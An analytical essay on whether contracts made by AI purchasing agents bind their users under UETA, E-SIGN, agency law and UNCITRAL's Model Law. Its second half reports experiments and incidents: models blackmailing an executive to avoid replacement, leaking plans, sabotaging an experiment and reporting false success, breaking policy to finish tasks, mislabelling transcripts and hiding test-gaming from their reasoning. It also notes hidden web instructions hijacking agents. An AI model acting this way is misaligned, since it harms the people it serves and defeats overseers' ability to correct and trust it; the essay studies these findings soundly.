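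UETA's drafters wanted to remove obstacles created by laws written for paper. One study had found more than 2,500 state laws that required people to keep their cancelled cheques. The Act gives electronic records and signatures the same standing as paper ones if both sides have agreed to deal electronically. The drafters stressed that it is "NOT a general contracting statute", so courts must still look to other law on mistake or authority.

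A state can replace E-SIGN's general rules by adopting UETA. New York has its own statute, which doesn't mention electronic agents, and Proskauer expects a court there might apply E-SIGN or look to UETA for guidance.

### A tool that might learn

Both statutes use the term *electronic agent*, which doesn't mean a legal agent. Section 2(6) of UETA defines it as a program or other automated means used independently to start an action or respond to electronic records "without review or action by an individual". E-SIGN's definition, in 15 U.S.C. § 7006, adds "at the time of the action or response", so a program can qualify even if its user set limits beforehand or reads a log afterwards. The purchasing agent qualifies when it accepts the supply contract without anyone reviewing it. If an employee had read and approved the contract first, the supplier could rely on that approval and wouldn't need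 a special rule.

The drafters had simple systems in mind. In one of their examples, a carmaker's computer sends an order to a supplier's computer when it receives information within programmed limits, and the supplier's computer confirms the order. The carmaker's computer places the order without human review, under conditions that a person set in advance.

In their official comment on the definition, UETA's drafters called an electronic agent a tool of the person who uses it, and said that person is generally responsible for the results because "the tool has no independent volition of its own". But they also thought that programs with "the ability to act autonomously, and not just automatically" might appear while the Act was still in use. They quoted a 1996 article about computers that could learn from experience, modify their own programs and devise new instructions. The drafters wrote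 that courts could interpret the definition accordingly if such programs appeared.

A court could take this to mean that contracts made through a learning system are as valid as any others. It could also reason that software with something like volition is no longer just a tool, so there is less reason to hold its user responsible. The first reading fits the comment better, because the drafters wanted courts to recognise the new capabilities within the definition and didn't suggest releasing users from responsibility. Still, the drafters said they held users responsible because tools have no will of their own, and they gave no other reason that would apply if that stopped being true.

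### Contracts that nobody read

A contract normally requires each side to show that it agrees. Section 14 of UETA allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if "no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did, which rules out the argument that nobody agreed when two programs exchanged an offer and an acceptance. The section also allows a contract between an electronic agent and a person. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts* reproduces the section almost word for word, as does FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*.

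According to the official comment, "the requisite intention flows from the programing and use of the machine". Proskauer points out that this seems to assume that the machine's programmer and user want roughly the same thing. That holds for a carmaker that sets up its own ordering system, but an AI agent's developer may have interests the user doesn't share, such as sending business to a partner's shop. Proskauer doubts that a difference like this would shift liability away from the user, but expects larger differences to raise harder questions.

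With the supply contract, the developer intended to build a general purchasing tool and the company intended to buy 200 chairs. Neither had a three-year commitment in mind. If a court says that the intention to make one flowed from programming and use, it is really deciding who should bear the risk. There may be good reasons for that decision, but they can't be based on what anyone intended.

Under section 14, a contract may form through an electronic agent's actions, but not every click forms one, and ordinary contract law determines the terms. This matters when an AI agent accepts extra terms while making an authorised purchase. A newsletter article by TinyFish describes an experiment in which an AI agent had to subscribe to a creator on a mock website. The agent agreed to share the user's data for personalised advertising because it had concluded that the step was necessary. Under section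 14, the user couldn't escape the term just because no person had seen it, but could still argue that the agreement was invalid for another reason.

The company may also have trouble relying on its ignorance after the contract is in place. Under section 15, an electronic record can count as received "even if no individual is aware of its receipt". Suppose the supply contract allows the company to cancel within five days of receiving a confirmation. If the confirmation goes to the mailbox the company uses for purchases, the five days can run out before anyone at the company learns the contract exists.

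### Whose act it was

Section 9 of UETA attributes an electronic record or signature to a person if it was "the act of the person". Under the official comment, a person's acts include those of human agents and of an electronic agent, "i.e., the tool". The drafters added the rule so that no one could attribute a signature to a machine instead of the person operating or programming it.

The comment gives three examples. In the first, a person types their own name on an emailed purchase order. In the second, an employee types the person's name "pursuant to authority". In the third, the person's computer issues an order after receiving stock information "within particular parameters". In the last two examples, the employee and the computer stay within their limits. The drafters didn't say what happens when an employee lacks authority or a computer goes beyond its parameters.

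The company could argue that the $60,000 contract fell outside its parameters and so was not its act. The supplier could cite UETA's prefatory note, where the drafters wrote that the actions of machines "programmed and used by people will bind the user of the machine". The supplier's argument is probably stronger under UETA, though the prefatory note isn't part of the statute, and under section 9(b) the effect of an attributed signature depends on the circumstances and other law.

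E-SIGN has a similar gap. Under section 7001(h), nobody may deny a contract legal effect "solely because" an electronic agent helped form it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Congress didn't define "legally attributable". According to TinyFish, the Senate report on an earlier version of the bill left attribution to existing common-law principles. UETA's drafters also wrote that section 9 doesn't alter the existing rules on attribution.

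Both statutes therefore return the court to the common law. For a human delegate, the court would start by asking whether the delegate had actual or apparent authority. Calling the software a tool skips that question. A typewriter doesn't need authority because a person chooses every word it prints. But the purchasing agent chose the supplier and the length of the contract, so calling it a tool hides the fact that the company's staff didn't make those choices.

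### Four defences that the Act left out

A working group raised this problem before the Act was finished. Its preliminary memorandum to UETA's drafters, which TinyFish dates to 1999, proposed treating an electronic agent's operations as the user's own acts, but letting the user keep defences for lack of authority, malfunction, hijacking and "unpredictable operation". UETA does not include a list of such defences.

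A lack-of-authority defence would let the company argue that its $20,000 ceiling ruled out the supply contract. A malfunction defence might apply if a software fault deleted the ceiling from the AI agent's instructions. A hijacking defence could apply if a hidden line on a web page led the agent to buy an expensive warranty.

UETA deals with hijacking only as a matter of proof. According to the official comment to section 9, a security procedure can help rebut a claim that a hacker intervened. Such a procedure would be little help to a company whose AI agent obeyed a hidden instruction. The agent would have placed the order through the company's real account with the correct credentials, so every check would confirm that the order was genuine.

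A defence for unpredictable operation would have been the most generous to users. People choose AI agents partly to avoid planning every step, so a user could nearly always say that a particular step was unpredictable. A company could keep the good bargains and escape the bad ones by calling them unpredictable. Suppliers would then have reason to charge more or refuse to deal with AI agents, which would work against the drafters' aim of making electronic trade more certain.

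In *Agent*, Reagle (1999) approached the same subject as an engineer. Reagle complained that legal writers were preoccupied with whether programs could be intelligent or have intentions, and thought it more important to study how programs were likely to fail their users. The user might be unsure what they want and express it ambiguously, the software might record clear wishes badly, or it might record them accurately but act on them with poor results.

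In the chair order, the company may have failed to mention long contracts, or the AI agent may have recorded the $20,000 ceiling as an annual budget, or understood the ceiling and ignored it. The supplier would see the same acceptance in each case and couldn't have prevented any of them. This is a good reason to let an innocent supplier enforce the contract and leave the company to seek compensation from the developer. That arrangement is less satisfactory if the company can't get compensation. Proskauer reports that the terms for early AI agent devices generally disclaimed responsibility for what the products did and called for users to cover claims against the developer.

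### When the software makes the mistake

Section 10 of UETA is most useful for protecting people from their own errors, not from their software's. Suppose an employee orders chairs on a supplier's automated website and types 2,000 instead of 200. If the website gave the employee no chance to prevent or correct the error, the employee can undo the order by promptly telling the supplier and taking reasonable steps to return the chairs, provided the employee hasn't used or benefited from them. The parties can't remove this protection by contract.

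That rule covers an error "made by the individual" in dealing with another person's electronic agent. The official comment calls an error by the electronic agent a system error. The parties must resolve a system error under any security procedure they agreed on or under the general law of mistake.

The Future of Privacy Forum, in *From Chatbot to Checkout*, suggests that people may avoid transactions entered into by AI shopping agents if they had no chance to correct an error. This is plausible if a shopper makes a mistake while instructing a seller's shopping assistant, since that assistant is the electronic agent of another person. It is much less plausible if the assistant is the shopper's own, because the seller received exactly the order the assistant sent, and the shopper made no error in dealing with the seller's system.

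Under the American law of mistake, a party can sometimes cancel a contract if it was wrong about a basic assumption of the deal. If only one party was mistaken, it usually has to show that the other had reason to know of the mistake, or that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. It also must not have taken on the risk of the mistake.

The company would find it hard to claim mistake, because it never thought about the supply contract and so had no mistaken belief about its terms. Its best argument is that it assumed the AI agent would stay below $20,000. The supplier can reply that the company accepted the risk of being wrong when it let software sign contracts unsupervised. If the AI agent overestimated how much furniture the company would need, the company is still bound, because the law of mistake doesn't excuse poor forecasts.

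Proskauer gives a smaller example of the same difficulty. A user tells an AI tool to buy running shoes for under $100, and it buys a pair from Britain for £250. The shop sees an ordinary sale at its normal price and has no reason to suspect anything went wrong.

### Whether the supplier knew that a machine was buying

On the tool view, the supply contract probably binds the company unless the supplier had reason to know of the problem. Knowing only that the buyer was a machine isn't enough, because section 14 of UETA covers contracts made by machines, and an automated buyer can have a budget of $20,000 or $2 million.

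But the fact can matter together with other evidence. If the AI agent requested 200 chairs "for at most $20,000" in its first message, a supplier that replied with a $60,000 contract had reason to doubt that the buyer wanted it. The case for cancelling would be even stronger if the supplier had put text on its page that only software would read, telling AI agents to accept the longest contract available. The supplier would then have known that a machine was buying and taken advantage of it.

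Sellers may have no way to tell how closely a person was involved. Reagle worked on a system that compared users' privacy preferences with websites' practices and could accept those practices automatically. A website that received an acceptance didn't know whether the user had just approved the terms, had set general preferences earlier, or had told the program to follow a consumer group's recommendations. Reagle suggested that automated agreements might indicate how closely the user was involved.

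Companies are now developing protocols that do something similar. The Future of Privacy Forum recommends that providers of shopping agents use them to communicate the limits of an agent's authority. A supplier that profits from large orders may prefer not to know the limit, because knowing it would weaken its claim. A court could discourage suppliers from ignoring limits sent in a standard format by treating them like suppliers that leave a buyer's letter unopened. Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity raises the separate question of whether a seller can exclude AI agents from its website altogether.

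Under Zambia's 2009 statute, *Electronic Communications and Transactions* (ICT Policy Africa, 2009), a party that deals with an electronic agent isn't bound by the terms unless a natural person representing that party could have reviewed them beforehand. If the supplier also sells through software, the company could try to use this rule to escape the supply contract. But the rule requires only that review was possible, so the company would have to argue that nobody could have read a contract that its AI agent found and accepted within seconds. The supplier would answer that the company could have told its agent to wait.

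### What the programmer knew

When both sides use software, there may be nobody on either side who knows about the deal when it is made. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). B2C2 used a program to trade cryptocurrency on Quoine's exchange. Its programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per unit of ether, another cryptocurrency, for times when the exchange showed too few orders to calculate a normal price. In April 2017 a failure at Quoine left the exchange with almost no orders. While closing the positions of customers who had traded with borrowed money, Quoine's software bought ether for them at B2C2's fallback price, about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

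Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake and that B2C2 should not be allowed to profit from it. The majority held that what mattered was what the programmer knew, from the writing of the program up to the time of the trades. As TinyFish explains, the majority reasoned that a *deterministic* program can do only what its programmer put into it. The programmer had not set the fallback price to exploit such a mistake, so B2C2 won. Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of such a price.

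The majority limited its reasoning to deterministic programs, but the main difficulty with AI agents is unpredictability rather than randomness. An engineer can set an AI model to give the same answer whenever it receives the same text, and the answer can still surprise everyone who built it. Asking what the programmer knew makes sense if the programmer could have predicted the program's response. The people who trained the purchasing agent's model could not have done so, because the agent formed its plan after reading a price list they had never seen.

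Suppose the supplier also uses an AI agent, and the purchasing agent tells it about the $20,000 ceiling. The sales agent proposes the three-year contract anyway, and no employee of the supplier sees the conversation. If only the programmers' knowledge counted, the supplier could claim it didn't know about the limit. It could not claim that if a human salesperson had read the same message, so it would benefit from having replaced the salesperson with software.

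Mance's approach is easier to adapt because a court can read the messages the sales agent received and ask what a reasonable salesperson would have understood from them. The court doesn't need to decide whether the sales agent knew anything. This test is close to the objective standard Ayres and Balkin proposed for wrongs involving software.

Part of the majority's reasoning also remains useful, because the court looked beyond what the programmer knew when writing the code. If a manager at the supplier learns that the sales agent keeps signing buyers to contracts above their stated limits, and leaves it running, the supplier can hardly claim ignorance about the next contract. For an AI agent, the people whose knowledge matters will often be those who operate it and see its results, rather than those who trained the model.

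### The UN rule on unexpected actions

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its *Model Law on Automated Contracting* in July 2024. Like UETA, it is a template that has legal force only where a legislature enacts it. It covers AI systems as well as simpler programs. The parties may agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they haven't, the law attributes the actions to the person who used the system to perform them, which is close to the tool view.

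The Model Law adds a rule that UETA lacks. The other party can't rely on an automated system's action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. The parties can agree to a different rule.

If the supplier saw the $20,000 ceiling, it should have known that the company didn't expect a $60,000 contract. The company would still have to show that it could not reasonably have expected one. That should be easy if the AI agent had always obeyed its limits, but harder if the agent had exceeded them twice that month and the company had kept using it. If the supplier saw only a normal acceptance, the contract would bind the company, however much it surprised the company.

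This rule improves on the law of mistake because the company wouldn't have to describe its ignorance of the contract as a mistaken belief about it. It also avoids the main danger of the unpredictable-operation defence proposed to UETA's drafters in 1999, since a supplier that had no warning keeps its contract. The rule helps less when a company's AI agent makes small, plausible errors, because a supplier will rarely have reason to notice that the agent has bought a slightly worse chair than the company wanted.

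### Authority in place of the tool view

Some scholars would prefer courts to ask whether the software had authority. Fischer's *Computers as Agents* made an early proposal of this kind for the American law of sales. In *Contracting with Electronic Agents* (2001), Anthony Bellia argued that the law should not hold users to everything their software agrees to, and that agency law is a better guide to which exchanges should bind them. Consent is central to his argument. A company that gives an AI agent a spending limit has consented to purchases within that limit, but it is hard to find consent to anything above it.

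Samir Chopra and Laurence White developed the case further in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011). They argue that agency law tends to put the loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, and they distinguish three sources of unwanted contracts:

- In a *specification error*, the software follows rules that the user stated badly. The company might have set a ceiling for each payment when it meant one for the whole order.
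- In an *induction error*, software with some discretion draws the wrong conclusion about what the user would accept. The AI agent might notice that the company has often bought in bulk and infer that it would welcome a three-year contract.
- In a *malfunction error*, a technical fault stops the software from applying the user's rules.

The company can usually best prevent a specification error, because it writes the order. The supplier may be able to prevent the loss from an induction error if a buyer in the company's position would obviously refuse the offer. Under the tool view, a court would treat both errors alike, and the company would have to rely on the law of mistake for protection. Under the authority view, a court would ask from the start what the company had permitted and what the supplier could reasonably believe.

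The law firm DAC Beachcroft applies the test to an AI agent that is instructed to encourage sales on a company's website and offers a visitor a discount the company wouldn't normally give. The firm treats the offer as an example of implied authority, because it follows from the instruction, and of apparent authority, because the visitor would naturally assume that the agent represents the company. So the authority view doesn't always favour the user, especially one who gave broad instructions and had the agent deal with customers.

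The approaches give different answers for the $60,000 contract mainly when the supplier had no sign of a limit:

| Approach | Supplier had no sign of the $20,000 ceiling | Supplier saw the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Tool view, with the law of mistake | The contract probably binds the company | The company can probably cancel |
| Authority | It binds the company only if the company led the supplier to believe the AI agent could sign | It does not bind the company |
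| UNCITRAL Model Law | It binds the company | The supplier can't rely on it if the company could not reasonably have expected it |

One objection to the authority view is that software can't agree to act for anyone and isn't a legal person. Chopra and White answer that enslaved people in ancient Rome made contracts for their masters although Roman law did not treat them as persons. A legal system can therefore give authority to a delegate without rights, but to do the same for software, American courts would have to depart from the Restatement, which requires a legal agent to be a person.

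A more practical objection is that if the company escapes the contract, the supplier may have nobody to sue, even if it has already started making the furniture. When a human clerk signs without authority and the contract fails, the supplier can usually sue the clerk, because the law treats people who claim to act for someone as promising that they have the power to do so. An AI agent can't pay damages for breaking that promise.

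Under the authority view, a company could also benefit from secrecy. It might give its AI agent a low private ceiling, see how each contract turns out, then ratify the profitable ones and disown the rest. Apparent authority prevents much of this, but it protects a first-time supplier less. That supplier would also have to trust the company's account of the ceiling.

Ayres and Balkin would make it harder for users to escape these contracts. According to TinyFish, they argue that contract law depends on what people communicate and not on their private intentions, so a principal that uses an AI agent to make contracts can't avoid them by claiming not to know what the agent did. This argument is persuasive if only the company and its software knew about the ceiling, but much weaker if the supplier had read it, because the company had then communicated the ceiling too.

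For these reasons, the tool view is a sensible default when a supplier has acted in good faith, and a rule like the Model Law's is a sensible exception. Both push the company to limit what its AI agent can sign, and the company can do that more easily than a supplier can guess at instructions it hasn't seen. The tool view is hardest on consumers, who may be unable to set such limits and who use an agent on terms its developer wrote.

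Courts might also reduce what the company owes without cancelling the contract's effects entirely. TinyFish mentions a view that tort law may suit uncertain bargains between AI agents better than contract law. Contract damages normally aim to give the supplier the profit it expected from three years of sales. Tort damages would normally aim to put the supplier back where it was before the deal, so the company might pay for the wood the supplier had already cut for the first delivery, but not for the furniture it would have sold in the third year.

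## Experiments on whether AI models adopt aims nobody assigned

An AI agent can sign an unwanted contract because it misread its instructions. It would be more troubling if the agent understood them but broke a rule to carry them out, or abandoned them for something else. An employer is usually liable for an employee who breaks a rule to do the job, but not for one who leaves the job to pursue their own ends, which the law calls a frolic. Researchers have tested AI models for both kinds of behaviour by giving them simulated jobs, adding a temptation or an obstacle, and recording what they do.

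### Blackmail and leaks in a simulated company

The best-known study is *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in June 2025. *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) describes its design. The researchers put 16 models from several developers in charge of a fictional company's email. In many runs they also gave the model a harmless goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. The model could learn from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down and replace it. In other runs nobody threatened the model, but the company had turned away from the goal it gave the model, and a competitor asked for confidential plans.

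| Harmful act | Pressure on the model | How often models did it |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening to reveal the executive's affair | Replacement | 79% to 96% in five leading models, with Claude Opus 4 at 96% |
| Sending confidential plans to a competitor | A change in the company's direction | 4% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 6% in GPT-4o, but 99% or 100% in GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Google's Gemini models |
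| Cancelling an emergency alert that would have saved the executive's life | Replacement | About 60% on average, and 94% in DeepSeek-R1 |

In control runs without these pressures, the only misconduct was a single leak by Llama 4 Maverick, so the pressures seem to have caused the rest. The rates are for models from 2025 and earlier, which their developers have since replaced.

The blackmail is hard to classify in legal terms. When the model had the goal of promoting American industry and its replacement would not pursue it, blackmail was an instrumental subgoal, because the model had to keep running to pursue that goal. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) likewise attributes such behaviour to the pursuit of a goal, combined with tools and awareness of the situation, rather than to a survival instinct. But in some runs the emails said that the replacement had exactly the same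 goals, and in others the model had no explicit goal. In those runs blackmail did not serve the company's aims, so it looks like a substituted goal. This is uncertain, though, because Claude Opus 4 wrote in one run that it could not verify the claim about its replacement. If it acted on that doubt, the blackmail was instrumental.

The leaks served a goal the company had assigned but no longer wanted. A human clerk who sent plans to a competitor out of attachment to the company's old mission could hardly claim to be serving the company.

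### What training has changed since

According to Anthropic, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in the original test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes some of the training methods behind the improvement. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI system declining to do wrong in similar situations. Its average rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15% across three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%.

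A very different kind of example, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, worked equally well with far less text. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about well-behaved AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

These results could matter in a lawsuit against a developer. A training method that cuts misconduct from 22% to 3% is a good candidate for a reasonable alternative design under American product law. A developer would also find it harder to defend itself with a low test score alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after Anthropic trained it on cases resembling the test, but it still misbehaved far more often than later Claude models in unfamiliar situations.

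### Forbidden shortcuts to the assigned goal

The more useful experiments for the law of delegation give a model an ordinary task and a tempting way to break the rules. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven simulated office and computing tasks. One task was to stop a cloud service from slowing down when its budget ran short. The AI agent could scale the service down or ask for more money. It also had a tool that could move credits from another team, but company policy forbade such transfers without the finance department's approval.

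The researchers ran each task in eight versions, three times per model, for 1,680 runs in all. Models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The published differences between versions imply that the policy permitted the shortcut in 18 of the 86 runs, so those were not unauthorised.

How often models took the shortcut depended most on whether they could finish the job properly. With the shortcut forbidden, models took it in 4 of 210 runs when the permitted route was open and in 37 of 210 when that route was blocked. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. When the shortcut was allowed, models took it much less often if it didn't help with the task, which suggests that they usually took it because it was useful.

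Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the records of all 86 cases and found that 83 supported the interpretation that the model was taking a shortcut to complete its task. In 74 of those, the model had tried the official route first. In 69, it had opened the policy or other document that set the limit before breaking that limit. In these cases, the model used unauthorised means to pursue an assigned goal. A human clerk who did the same would, like the clerk with the found password, lack actual authority but probably still be acting within the scope of employment.

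When the budget task was blocked, GPT-5.5 reported the remaining shortfall and left the task unfinished, which is closer to the conduct expected under agency law. A deployer can encourage this. In a small follow-up, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. Adding a reminder of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, as did adding an approved way to report that the task was stuck. A company that gave its purchasing agent a strict price limit and no way to report failure might therefore have been careless itself.

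An older test, built by He and colleagues in 2025, measures instrumental subgoals more directly, but only in what models write. Its 76 tasks cover six kinds of behaviour, including evading shutdown, self-replication and hiding unwanted conduct. A second AI model judges whether each answer shows such behaviour.

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used the tasks to test whether rewarding a model for verifiably correct answers, for example in mathematics, makes it more inclined towards subgoals such as self-preservation. They followed one open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. Before preference-based training and the reward stage that came after it, 25.0% of the model's answers expressed such subgoals. The share peaked at 46.1% early in the reward stage and fell to 11.8% by the end. So training towards a goal doesn't steadily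 increase such answers, at least in this model.

The absolute rates are less reliable than the decline. Two AI judges agreed on about 69% of answers on average, and on only 55% at the peak. Some prompts also encourage the behaviour. In one, a model organising a climate conference must explain how it would handle sceptics and include steps that people might not immediately notice, so a model that answers with a covert plan is partly following instructions.

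### Temporary aims that outlast their purpose

An instrumental subgoal could become a substituted goal if an AI agent kept pursuing it after the subgoal had served its purpose, like a purchasing agent that goes on trading after the chairs arrive. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested four models for something similar by having them manage a simulated investment fund. They ran each condition with 20 random variations.

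In one condition, the fund's instructions set a goal of maximising profit or minimising carbon emissions, and emails and news articles then pressed the model towards the other goal. Arike and colleagues measured *goal drift* as the fall, under this pressure, in the share of its budget that the model put into stocks that suited its assigned goal. A fall from 80% to 60% scored 0.2. When the instructions only stated that the goal was profit, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. An explicit order to ignore emissions almost eliminated the drift.

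In another condition, the model had to pursue profit as a step towards reducing emissions, then switch to reducing emissions directly. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of profit-seeking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet still invested correctly after 64. Models failed more often by keeping their old stocks than by buying more of the wrong ones.

The researchers' best explanation, which they call only suggestive, is that the models copied the pattern of their earlier actions. If so, the drift was not much like a frolic, because an employee who carries on with yesterday's task out of habit is still trying to do the job, though badly. A court that applied the rules for employees to AI agents could hold the company liable for this kind of drift, even though the agent was no longer pursuing the current goal.

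In the same simulation, *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found almost no drift over 30 rounds of pressure in any of the newer models tested. But when a newer model took over partway through from a GPT-4o mini that had already drifted, it often continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently.

A company could cause such a handover by upgrading its software mid-task, or by letting one AI agent pass work to another. If the second agent read a log full of chair trades and went on trading, neither a person nor that agent would have come up with the aim. The company would still have arranged or allowed the handover.

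### Models that override the person in charge

The clearest examples of substituted goals come from *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the blackmail study with newer models. In one scenario, an AI agent at a fictional AI laboratory was in charge of a training experiment on another model. The agent had objected on ethical grounds, but its manager had decided to go ahead. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times for each of 12 models.

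Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of its 20 runs, 11 times in secret. In one of these, it altered the experiment so that it would have no effect, reported success, and admitted what it had done only when questioned directly. Kimi K2.6 was the only other model to act covertly, making an unauthorised backup in one run. Many models interfered openly. Claude Opus 4.6 paused or changed the experiment and told the team in 13 runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in 7.

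The AI agent's assigned goal was to run the experiment, and sabotaging it did not serve that goal. Open interference also exceeded the agent's authority, but the laboratory could at least reverse it.

Lynch and colleagues also had models label transcripts as "compliant" or "non-compliant". In every transcript, another model had refused an instruction, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". The prompt said that developers would use transcripts with that label to discourage similar behaviour in future models. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. When the prompt instead said that developers would discourage whatever was labelled "compliant", its error rate fell to 3.3%.

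The transcripts were identical, so the difference must come from what the grader read about how the labels would be used. The grader was assigned to label accurately but apparently aimed instead to protect refusals it considered right. Models from other developers made far fewer errors, but the researchers had chosen transcripts involving values that Claude models tend to defend. When graders could decline to answer, most Claude models usually did, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong label in 26.7% of cases.

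*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports a related tendency in programming agents, which broke their instructions more often over time when the pressure to do so matched a safety-related value such as security. A human employee who disobeys on principle acts on a personal conviction, but a model's values come largely from its training. The company that ordered the work could therefore reasonably argue that the developer, which chose the training, should answer for those values.

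### Whether contrived scenarios are good evidence

Critics object that the researchers wrote the scenarios to produce misconduct. The blackmail study left the model with few options, because emails showed that other employees had already failed to change the executive's mind. Salib accepts that many models would have tried persuasion first if the scenario had left that option open, and that the study doesn't predict blackmail by 96% of AI office assistants. *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* reports the further objection that one line in the model's instructions caused much of the self-preservation. The same discussion includes the reply that people who write instructions for real AI agents will often word them badly too.

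Ambiguous instructions are a more serious problem when inferring purpose. In another set of experiments, models solving mathematics problems interfered with their own shutdown. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that a later analysis traced much of this to unclear instructions. A model that interprets its instructions as requiring it to finish first has misunderstood its principal, but has not necessarily adopted an aim of its own. For this reason, Wiedermann-Möller's team designed its own tasks with clear policies, and the misconduct became rare but did not disappear.

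Models may also have been acting out a role. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic now lean towards the view that Claude took the blackmail prompt for the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AI systems do in fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI system a name other than Claude.

Role-play is a weak objection to the claim that such models can be dangerous, because a real threat is just as bad for the executive who receives it if the sender was imitating a science-fiction character. It is a stronger objection to conclusions about the models' goals, because a model that is continuing a story may be pursuing neither the company's goal nor a substitute for it.

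A model that recognises a test may act differently in real use. Salib points out that models in the blackmail study behaved better when they suspected a test, so the results could understate the danger. Lynch and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal representation of being tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro fits this pattern less well. It voiced suspicion of a test in 12 of its 20 laboratory runs, and it secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8.

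A court cannot learn from these studies how often AI agents adopt such aims in use. Lynch and colleagues searched for failures and refined their scenarios against particular models, so they warn against using their rates to rank models. A model with no failures in 20 runs could also still have a true failure rate of almost 14%. Evidence about real use has to come from events such as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

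A court may not need to know how often models act this way, though. To decide whether harm was foreseeable, it can ask whether the defendant should have known that a model might do so under certain conditions. After 2025, a developer could hardly say that nobody had thought of an AI agent leaking its user's documents, but it could still argue that the conditions in the experiment were nothing like those in the case.

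### Written reasoning as evidence of purpose

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and some of it reads like an admission of intent. Before drafting its threat to the executive, Kyle, GPT-4.5 wrote that the best move was "to leverage Kyle's sensitive personal situation". Salib, a law professor, argues that a court would treat such words from a human extortionist as proof of intent. Like Gervais and Nay's functional reading of intent, this argument doesn't require the model to have real intentions.

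The goal a model states sometimes matches what it does. When Arike and colleagues asked models at the end of a simulation what goal they were following, the models that had drifted most also named the wrong goal most often. Yao's proposal to identify frolics from an AI agent's log depends on what the agent writes matching what it does.

But written reasoning can omit the important part. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) includes a passage from Google's October 2026 safety report on its model Gemini 4 Argon. The passage describes a small training run, not part of any released model, that put pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Over the run, signs that the model was gaming its tests rose by 26%, while words associated with gaming fell by 61%. The share of gaming that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

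Reasoning can also be uninformative without any such pressure. According to *why do models task game*, which mainly examines DeepSeek v4 Pro, models that misreport their work often write no plan to deceive. In a typical entry, the model just writes that it will now summarise what it has done. The log doesn't show whether the false summary reflects an intention to deceive or only a bad habit.

A court could still use written reasoning, but as what Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues call "defeasible evidence", meaning evidence that other facts can outweigh. A written plan to break a rule should count for more than the absence of one. If the purchasing agent writes that it will use the password it found to get a better price, and then does so, the plan and the act support each other. The company can't rely on a log that contains only "checking prices" to show an innocent mistake. Even an incriminating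 plan needs support from the agent's actions, since the model may have been continuing a story when it wrote the plan.

Yao would hold gaps in the records against the company that kept them, but even a complete log can mislead if training taught the model to leave things out of its reasoning. An injured person would therefore want to know whether the developer had ever rewarded or penalised the model for the content of that reasoning.

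Repeating the task with one fact changed may give better evidence of purpose. Lynch and colleagues' grading experiment did this by reversing how the labels were used. In a dispute about the chair trading, an expert could give the same AI agent the same order with a ceiling of $25,000. If the agent still traded chairs despite having plenty of money, it probably wasn't trading to pay for the order. The expert would need many runs because a model's behaviour varies. The results would show what the model tends to do rather than what it did on the day. The expert would also need the same version of the model, which the developer may have withdrawn.

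## Incident reports of AI agents that chose harmful or unauthorised means

Experiments show how AI models behave in situations researchers designed. In 2026, people also reported AI agents that had done real harm, either in everyday use or by getting out of a test. Four of these incidents follow, starting with the one in which the agent stayed closest to its task. Each published account leaves out at least one fact that a court would want.

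### A sponsorship at Davos

One evening in January 2026, Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a very small technology company in San Francisco, asked an AI agent to arrange for him to speak at the World Economic Forum in Davos. According to The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, while he slept the agent looked for people connected with the event, texted them, and tried to negotiate a speaking slot or at least some meetings. It succeeded after a long conversation with a businessman in Switzerland, but it had also agreed that Heyneman would pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship.

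Heyneman couldn't pay. The organisers threatened to bar him from the event, and he ended up paying nearly €4,000 just to attend.

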